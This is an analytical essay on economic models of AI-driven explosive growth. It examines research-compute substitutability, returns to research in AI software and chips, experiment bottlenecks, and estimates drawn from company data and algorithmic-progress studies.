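The model has no separate input for experiments, although they may be the main limit on software research. If experiments account for half the cost of that research, and need the same amount of computing however efficient software becomes, then 1% better software raises research effort by only 0.5%. Recalculating the six-year scenario on this basis reduces the strength of the combined loops from 1.33 to 0.99, just too weak for an explosion. If better software proportionally reduced the computing that experiments need, the figure would return to 1.33. The dispute over whether small experiments can replace large ones therefore affects this model's forecast for output as well as for software.

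The simple condition also relies on σ = 1, which means that tasks keep their share of costs however cheap they become. Automating 20% of hardware research then gives AI labour a permanent elasticity of 0.2 there. If σ is 0.5, the automated tasks' share of costs falls to 0.25% once AI does a hundred times as much work on them and people do the same amount as before on the rest. Hardware research then contributes 0.01 to the total instead of 1.

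New automation can make up for this loss by giving AI more of the tasks that still hold back research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The task model of Aghion and colleagues shows roughly how fast that is. To keep AI's share of costs from falling once machines do most tasks, automation needs to satisfy

rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ≥ (1 − σ) × growth of AI labour per human worker

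If AI labour grew tenfold a year, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by 68% a year with σ = 0.5, and by 80% a year with σ = 0.3. During an explosion, AI labour grows faster and faster, so this share must also shrink at an increasing rate, and it must reach zero by the time growth becomes infinite.

Estimates of this speed are much higher for AI research than for the wider economy. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research, based on METR's time horizon, implies that the human share would shrink by 92% a year, fast enough to meet the condition even with σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's figure for American business since 1950 is 1.7% a year. The 92% relies on test tasks that are tidier than most real work, and much of it comes from additional computing as well as better software. Still, the comparison suggests that weak links could stop holding back AI research while they continued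 to hold back most of the economy.

Automation also has to come with more AI labour, because a constant research population can't sustain exponential growth. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Elsewhere in the economy, firms can build more machines for newly automated tasks, so growth there relies less on efficiency.

Building those machines would take time, and the investment rates in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues are implausible. As growth approaches infinity, the stock of chips and factories would have to double within months and then within days. Under costs like those in *GATE*, each doubling would be more expensive than the last, even if the machines kept getting cheaper. This casts most doubt on the final stage of the explosion, because the early stages, in which growth rises from 3% to perhaps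 10%, don't require machines to be built nearly as fast.

### Why Jones and Tonetti's path is slower

In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, automation raises growth to only 2.5% a year by 2075. The table compares their assumptions with those of the other models.

| Model | σ between tasks | Work that AI or machines can take over | Pace of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Below 1 | Production, hardware and software research | Rises with the largest training run |
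| *GATE* | Below 1 | Production | Rises with computing for training and use |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 in the baseline | Production and all research | Set by the modellers |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | Production and all research | Close to its historical pace |

One difference is that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, with returns to research of about one third, while Davidson and colleagues model software and chips as separate technologies with much higher returns. Without those two sectors, the condition in Davidson and colleagues' model becomes 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1, and AI would have to take over 65% of tasks in both general research and production to meet it, instead of 13%. Separating AI technology from the rest therefore greatly lowers the required share, even with σ = 1.

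The value of σ matters at least as much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in American private business in 2023. If σ between tasks were 1, about 81% of income would go to machines, but only about 35% goes to capital. Even allowing for large errors in ChatGPT's estimates of automation, this gap is good evidence that σ is below 1 in production. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where nobody has a similar count of tasks and a company can rearrange the work much faster than a factory can.

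The rest of the gap comes from the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti project the historical record forward, while Davidson and colleagues choose a level of automation and ask what would follow. Neither method can show when AI will be able to do the tasks that still need people. Both models produce explosive growth if machines take over every task. Davidson and colleagues better describe what happens once AI automates AI and chip research, while Jones and Tonetti better describe how slowly an ordinary economy has automated so far.

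### Is research the main route to growth?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's essay on broad automation that speeding up research will not be AI's main effect on the economy, though a reader of these models might conclude that it will. According to official statistics, research funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for publicly funded research, which brings the total to about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour. Additional machines and buildings accounted for about half of that growth, and better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge accounted for much of the rest.

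They also compare the value of automating research and ordinary work. The country spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, which they estimate is roughly five times the elasticity for research. Even if research accounted for all productivity growth, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. An AI system able to do any job would therefore create more value in ordinary work than in research.

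The figure of one fifth probably understates the role of research, because firms install more machines when better technology makes them worth buying. In a standard growth model with labour's share of income at 60%, productivity growth of 0.4 percentage points a year eventually adds about 0.67 points a year to growth in output per worker. Research would then account for about 35% of the growth, which is still less than half.

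The condition for explosive growth partly supports Erdil and Barnett. Automating a tenth of production contributes nearly twice as much to the total as automating a tenth of general research. But automating a tenth of software research contributes as much as automating a tenth of production, and automating a tenth of hardware research contributes five times as much. Software and hardware research are also far smaller sectors. Davidson estimated in 2023 that tens of thousands of people worked on software research for leading AI systems, so replacing all of them would take much less AI labour than replacing a tenth of the world's workers. National accounts measure how much a sector contributes today, not how strongly its progress feeds back into itself.

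*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related criticism that Erdil and Barnett discuss the software loop, which they doubt would last, but leave out the loop in which AI improves chip technology. The reply also predicts that companies will automate AI research early, because AI researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies know the work well and have records of how their staff do it. Researchers can also discard bad ideas and keep the best, so AI could be useful in research while it is still often wrong, long before it could be trusted with surgery.

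Erdil and Barnett think research is harder to automate than it looks. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or planning long studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could also do most ordinary jobs. This argument works well for medicine but less well for AI research, which needs no laboratory. It also applies to much of chip research, where engineers have to make and test physical devices. Chip research is the sector with the largest weight in the condition for explosive growth.

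Both sides expect rapid growth eventually. Erdil and Barnett think growth could reach ten times today's rate or more, but only after AI has visibly replaced workers in many occupations. They expect output and technology to accelerate together, whereas according to the reply, research would accelerate first and the wider economy would follow.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Research could accelerate without the economy ever following if AI systems improve mainly at improving AI. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, feed back into AI research. AI research can therefore speed up even if the broad capabilities that raise economic output hardly change.

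Some tasks are easy to check automatically. A computer can measure within minutes whether a new program runs faster, and AI systems can learn from millions of such attempts. A negotiation, a building renovation or a year of managing a team is harder to score. Better algorithms may bring AI far beyond human ability at tasks that are easy to check, while a shortage of good data holds it back at those that are not.

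Broad capabilities keep accelerating only if the software feedback loop is strong enough to offset any weakening in the link from better algorithms to broad capabilities. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes software progress 15% faster but cuts the gain in broad capabilities from a given software improvement by 19%. Broad capabilities then grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93), so the effect on the economy keeps slowing down even though software progress keeps accelerating.

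Even within AI development, AI may help with only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. If each uses half the computing and AI cuts one's share to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. An acceleration measured over a few months could be such a spurt, especially if the gains came from one type of algorithm.

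Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is a deliberate simplification. Programming and mathematics are easy to check and have economic value, so a narrow acceleration would still raise output somewhat. AI systems working on narrow tasks might also discover a way to learn from far less data, which could quickly improve their broad capabilities. In the terms of Jones and Tonetti's model, a narrow acceleration would make machines much better at some tasks without reducing the number of weak links.

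### How sales pay for experiments

If AI progress accelerated without raising output or sales, it would have to continue with the chips that AI companies could already afford. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a financing loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys chips, and the chips help make better AI. The chips can train larger models, run AI researchers or run experiments. The earnings in the loop can be the whole economy's output or a single AI company's revenue.

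The difference between these versions explains how research could accelerate for years without much effect on GDP. World output was about $100 trillion when Davidson built his model. If a company's revenue tripled from $50 billion to $150 billion, it could buy three times as many chips at unchanged prices, yet the extra sales would equal only 0.1% of world output. But if revenue kept tripling every year, it would exceed $100 trillion after seven years. Well before then, further growth in research spending would require growth in the economy itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe this concern as running out of GDP. Chips would probably also become more expensive if the whole industry tried to expand so quickly.

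The financing loop can determine whether progress keeps accelerating. For that to happen in the model, the sum of the software loop and the loops that run through earnings must again exceed 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Contribution to the total | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Better software helps to improve software | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Earnings pay for training compute and data | 0.36 | 0.24 |
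| Earnings pay for experiments and AI researchers | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.04 | 0.86 |

A 1% rise in capability increases earnings by 0.6% in the strong-demand column and by 0.4% in the weak-demand column. The two columns are otherwise the same, including the technology and the difficulty of finding ideas. Progress keeps accelerating with strong demand but slows down with weak demand.

Earnings may respond weakly for the same reason that spending on artificial light fell as a share of the economy. If better AI halves the price of a service and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and revenue rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and revenue falls by 29%. Suppose the company spends a fixed share of revenue on experiments, and that even unlimited AI labour could speed up its research at most sixfold with today's experimental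 compute. In the CES formula, this maximum speed-up is proportional to experimental compute, so it would rise to about 8.5 times in the first case and fall to about 4.2 times in the second. In the second case, the limits on demand and on experiments would reinforce each other.

At first, weak demand might leave more chips for experiments, because a company with fewer customers than it expected could run experiments on many of its idle chips. A shortage would appear later, when the company couldn't afford to replace its chips or build a larger data centre.

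Customers also supply data. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth stays finite if an economy accumulates only data or only capital, but accumulating both can produce explosive growth because each makes the other more valuable. AI systems with few users would generate less data as well as less revenue, which could matter most for broad capabilities.

It is uncertain how closely research depends on sales, because outside investors currently fund much of AI companies' spending. They might continue to do so through years of disappointing revenue if they expected large profits later, and governments might provide funding for military reasons. But in Rungcharoenkitkul's model of a demand bottleneck, firms expect too few buyers and so abandon innovations that would work. If AI investors reasoned the same way, they could cut spending on experimental compute while sales were still growing.

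## Statistical estimates of research at AI companies

If AI companies spent less on experimental compute, the effect on research would depend on how well AI labour could make up for the missing experiments. The models above assume values for this substitutability (σ) and for the returns to research (r). Economists have begun to estimate both from company accounts, staff numbers and records of past software progress.

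### Can researchers replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu produced the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. To find σ, they measured how far companies changed their mix of staff and computing when relative prices changed. The equation they fit is

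log(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies increased their compute per employee by more than enough to offset the lower price. The baseline estimate of σ is therefore 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing leads a company to use six times as much of it per employee and to triple its spending on computing relative to staff. Labour and compute would be substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not limit what AI labour could do.

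The second version of the estimate counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It divides research compute by the compute used for training, because a useful test has to grow with the models it is meant to improve. If chips halve in price while training runs grow eightfold, a test at one per cent of full size costs four times as much as before. By this measure, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

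Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
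| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A hidden factor, such as more productive researchers, could raise both wages and compute per employee. To account for this, the estimate in the last row uses only the part of the price changes that follows local wages for skilled workers, which an AI company presumably has little influence over.

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and computing complements rather than substitutes. The practical difference is small, because with equal starting weights 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace. Still, the finding of easy substitution depends on how one prices computing.

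Allowing for errors in the underlying data raises the main standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the second estimate then extends to about 0.7, the same as the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI used. So even if near-frontier experiments are the right measure, the data are too imprecise to show whether extra AI labour would achieve nothing or speed up research fivefold.

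The choice between the two versions matters more than the margin of error in either. In the model, software progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, but then human researchers alone would already be producing an explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they need to.

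### Gaps in the data and replies to critics

Much of the data is guesswork. The staff numbers include everyone at each company, from researchers to salespeople. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

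The least reliable figure is the one for research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same throughout the data. In the second version, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving only staff numbers to determine σ. The estimate near zero shows that, for a given amount of training compute, hiring barely responded to relative prices. It can't show how companies substituted between experiments and people, because the number of experiments never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

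Even so, when they first presented the results online, they said they would choose the second version if they had to. Their reason was that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. They acknowledged that this argument fails if both versions are wrong. They concluded that a shortage of compute could seriously hold back an intelligence explosion, but didn't put great weight on the evidence.

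One critic calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion. The reply was that a constant undercount doesn't affect σ, because the constant in the equation absorbs it, although such a large discrepancy should make everyone less sure of the result.

Another critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. If so, a company minimising its costs would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips, but Anthropic spends more on chips. This may be because companies can't hire good people fast enough, or because they get discounts on large orders of chips. The authors agreed that either could bias their estimate of σ, and suggested allowing for the previous year's staff numbers. They also accepted that they had treated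 all researchers as equal, so their results can't show whether smarter or faster researchers could replace experiments.

The most consequential objection was that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The authors accepted it for the first version, and agreed that acceleration could then continue even if labour and compute were complements. The correction also changes the estimate of σ, since the price of useful computing fell faster than the price of chips. If the relative price of chips fell by 30% a year and algorithms doubled in efficiency every eight months, a σ of 2.58 would become about 1.4. In the second version the correction makes no difference, because the gains in efficiency cancel out. A company could avoid this, at least for a while, by keeping its best model at a fixed level of capability and running tests on it that need less and less compute.

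### What spending on experiments reveals

Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% went to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who report the figure, cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. By his estimate, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for this work as for final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much for research as for training. Some of the difference probably comes from the sources defining training differently.

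The 90% figure is a share of compute and leaves out salaries, so it does not by itself show that experiments are the bottleneck. The Information's figures for OpenAI in 2024 were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute 59% of the two combined. If OpenAI divides its budget well between them, 10% more research compute would give it about 6% more research effort.

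That figure describes a small change from today's mix and is consistent with any value of σ. If compute accounts for 59% of costs, unlimited labour could speed up research at most 1.7-fold when σ is 0.5 and about 14-fold when σ is 0.83, but without limit when σ is 2. OpenAI's 2024 accounts would be the same in all three cases.

Estimating σ requires observing how compute's share of costs changes. If compute per employee doubled and nothing else changed, that share would fall from 59% to 42% with σ at 0.5 and rise to 67% with σ at 2. In practice, frontier models also keep growing, so a rising share could mean either that compute replaces people easily or that experiments have become more expensive and companies can't do without them.

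An experiment inside a company could distinguish between these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or using AI labour to make the trial cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Measuring the returns to research

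The other number to estimate is r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates it with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. This corresponds to an r of 0.63. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1.7, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

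Papers differ in how much research they represent, so economists need a measure of effort other than the number of papers. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) counted the authors who published in each of four fields and combined the counts with existing estimates of progress.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
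| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges include values well below 1. Each row uses a single average rate of progress, and the ranges assume that the number of authors is the right measure of effort. A narrower measure, such as the number of people working on the leading systems, often grows faster in a young field because it starts near zero, and faster growth in effort would lower r.

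Better data can change estimates of r a great deal. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of progress and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But this method works only when growth is steady, and fitting the full growth equation gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain progress of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish's progress would have been likely to slow.

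The effort in this case is experiments rather than people, which makes the case unusually relevant to AI research. According to the fitted equation, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. The data support a link between testing and progress, though Erdil and colleagues warn that other statistical controls could overturn it. Developers may also run more tests when the work looks promising, which would distort the estimate.

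The same method casts doubt on the familiar economy-wide estimate of about one third. American research effort and productivity both grew so steadily that 67 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Economists have other reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but the estimate of one third depends more on those reasons than on the data.

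### Counting compute as an input

Eth and Davidson raise these estimates because measures of training efficiency leave out improvements made after the main training run and new capabilities that efficiency gains can't capture. They suggest that accounting for either one could as much as double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and try methods that only work at a new scale. Researchers with a fixed stock would lose both advantages. These adjustments are judgements, and the remaining range allows very different outcomes. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, an r of 0.5 means each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software improves eightfold in seven months and the next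 doubling takes another eight. With an r of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite in under four months.

Ho and Whitfill explicitly adjust for compute. They first count published papers and find central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then replace papers with data from OpenAI since late 2022. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, staff by 0.85 and compute by 1.3, and compute accounted for about two thirds of research costs. The first row below follows from their figures, and the other two use their method.

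| What counts as research effort | Growth in effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Staff and compute, weighted by cost | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute, when only labour can grow | – | 0.32 |

Counting compute as a research input lowers the estimate of r for two reasons. First, compute has grown faster than staff, so including it means that more effort went into the same progress. Second, if the number of chips is fixed in future, better software increases only the labour part of research effort. Labour is a third of the total, so the effective r is a third as large, assuming σ = 1. Dividing the estimates based on papers by three in the same way lowers them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

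The second reduction disappears if better software proportionally reduces the compute that experiments need. The last row would then return to 0.96, too close to 1 to say whether progress would speed up or slow down. The first reduction may also be too large, since OpenAI has benefited from academic research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including that work would raise r. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 for efficiency belongs with the first row because it also leaves out experimental compute.

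### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat software efficiency as one number that applies to every model, large or small. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most widely used figure, a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

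They first took a small modern language model, reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes introduced since the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, made training 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements overlap. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data and other changes they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

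They then trained LSTMs, and the transformers that replaced them, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending the trend to the size of leading models in 2023 gives the following gains.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
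| Better division of computing between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes both depend on scale and together account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For a small model, progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would predict for a decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with about 20% of nine years of progress, based on a sevenfold gain, while the corresponding share in the table is 72%.

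Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to frontier scale from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend makes a large difference to the result. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the two trends is changed by 25%. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and didn't test improvements in training data.

The result complicates any estimate of r. If a company trains ever larger transformers without inventing anything, their efficiency keeps rising relative to an LSTM of the same cost. In one example from the study, measured progress is 63% a year against an LSTM and zero against an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that economists attribute to researchers may therefore have come from bigger training budgets.

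Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger for future progress with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the efficiency of algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that algorithms help only as long as A is smaller than T.

| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
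| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Doubling A from 50 to 100 doubles capability under both formulas. Under the second formula, a further tenfold increase adds nothing until training compute also increases. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could then discover excellent algorithms but have no computer large enough to benefit from them. This limit would remain even if they could run unlimited experiments.

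Nobody has shown that real algorithms behave this way. The pattern may have arisen because companies expected more computing power every year, which gave them good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent improvements are hard to spot early because they look modest in small tests. They detected the transformer's growing advantage in models that are tiny by current standards, which partly addresses this problem, but they already knew which design had won. A researcher with a thousand untested ideas would have to measure a trend for each one, which takes several runs per idea instead of one.

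### Does AI progress already sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine estimates like these to check whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for AI models. The condition is

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

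They set the returns to research at 1. Past data suggest that multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect. The condition then holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes software 15% more efficient and so adds another point.

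To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start, and use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That works out to about 9% per point. One extra point would then lead to 0.56 of a point in the next round and about 2.3 points in total before the effect died away. Reaching the threshold would have required a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

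Several of the inputs are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Threefold a year | Published estimate from 2024 |
| Growth in research effort | Threefold a year | Assumed from growth in staff and chips, leaving out the computing that runs AI researchers |
| ECI points per unit of software progress | 6.5 | Measured for training compute, assumed for software |
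| Productivity gain over 16 points | Fourfold | Staff survey, probably too high |

The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. More importantly, it describes the increase in staff output, and staff are only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research costs and σ = 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

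The finding that progress isn't yet self-sustaining depends on which measure of software progress one uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. With Gundlach and colleagues' slower rates, the threshold rises to 18% for pretraining at frontier scale (2.5-fold a year) and 42% for small models (1.5-fold a year).

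The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

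## The historical record of computer chip research

Estimates of the returns to AI software research rely on about a decade of patchy data. Chip research has a much longer record and is a harder test of what AI labour could do. Its measured returns to research are very high, so more researchers should bring large gains, but many of its experiments are physical and slow. An engineer with an idea for a smaller transistor has to wait for a factory to make some, and adding more engineers would not shorten that wait.

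### Eighteen times the research effort

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014 this pace took about 18 times as much research as in 1971, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). (This is the same Charles Jones who developed the weak-links argument.)

Bloom and colleagues explain their method in a 2017 working-paper version of their study. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of graduates the money could have hired.

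Measured this way, research effort grew by 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors per chip grew by 35%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 15%. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and between 0.1 and 0.2 for corn yields.

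Growth per researcher nevertheless fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues explain that research effort rose faster in chips than anywhere else, so the industry used up its easy ideas sooner.

The value of r depends on whose research counts. In the table, the last column is 35% divided by the growth in effort.

| Measure of research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
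|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Every firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates and memory-chip makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is weak evidence about the whole field. The other rows all give an r well above 1. They assume that the transistor count grew at a constant rate, and if progress has slowed, r is lower. However, computing per dollar, which is closer to what AI companies care about, also gives a recent r of about 5, according to a Forethought research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*.

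### Would AI labour have the same returns?

Bloom and colleagues express research effort as a number of people, but the spending behind that number also paid for laboratory equipment and materials. The r of 5 therefore describes what the industry achieved when it expanded its staff, machines and test production together. Abundant AI labour would expand only the equivalent of staff.

To allow for this, the Forethought note assumes that thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research, which reduces r to 3. (With r at 3, the condition for explosive growth would require automating about 18% of tasks in every sector, rather than 13%.) Davidson and colleagues then double r to 6, because better chips can train more capable models as well as run more of them. They lower it to 4 because the easiest ideas have already been found, and lower it again because experts see limits to current chip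 technology. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

Multiplying 5 by 60% is correct only if σ = 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI increases research labour tenfold while equipment and test production stay fixed, labour's share of costs falls from 60% to 13%. The effective r is then 5 × 0.13, or about 0.65, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating on AI labour alone. If σ is 0.83, the effective r is still about 2.4. The historical record can't show which σ is right, because research labour and experiments grew together.

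The same assumption about costs also lowers the ceiling. Davidson's hundredfold ceiling for hardware research corresponds to equipment making up 10% of costs. If everything except thinking makes up 40% of costs and ρ stays at −0.5, the ceiling is about sixfold.

But a sixfold acceleration would last much longer in chips than in software. If research effort jumps 6.25-fold and stays there, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, progress takes 12 years to fall back to its original pace. By then chips are nearly 10,000 times better, compared with 64 times better under Moore's law. In the earlier software example, where β was 1, growth returned to its original rate nine months after a similar jump in effort, when software had improved sixfold. High returns to research can therefore make up for a fairly low ceiling, provided chips have that much room to improve.

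The record also can't show how well the industry would cope with a sudden, large increase in researchers. An r of 5 is consistent with many values of λ, the short-run response to more effort. Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculation with λ at 0.75, and their results still imply an r of about 5. But with that λ, a hundredfold increase in effort would speed up progress only 32-fold at first.

Some of the measured returns may have come from outside chip research. Bloom and colleagues note that a discovery in another field, such as materials science, makes chip research look more productive. So r may overstate what chip researchers achieve by themselves, though this doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. However, if the data miss some research from the 1970s, effort grew more slowly than it seems, which would make r too low.

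Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips rose so fast that companies were willing to keep expanding research even as it became less productive. Sales also paid for new factories, where engineers could test new methods at full scale. If AI labour became abundant without similar growth in sales, chip companies might have far more ideas than production lines to test them on.

### From design to volume production

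A chip begins as a specification of what it must do and how much power it may use. Architects choose its main parts, and engineers describe its logic in code. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates, and engineers use other programs to arrange and connect the gates, a step called layout. Throughout, they run simulations and logical checks to verify that the chip will work. All of this happens on computers, so AI labour could speed up much of it.

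A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, and engineers test and package the finished chips. If they find a serious fault, they have to correct the design and wait for another production run. Checking the design more thoroughly beforehand can therefore save fabrication time, much as careful thought can save experiments in AI research.

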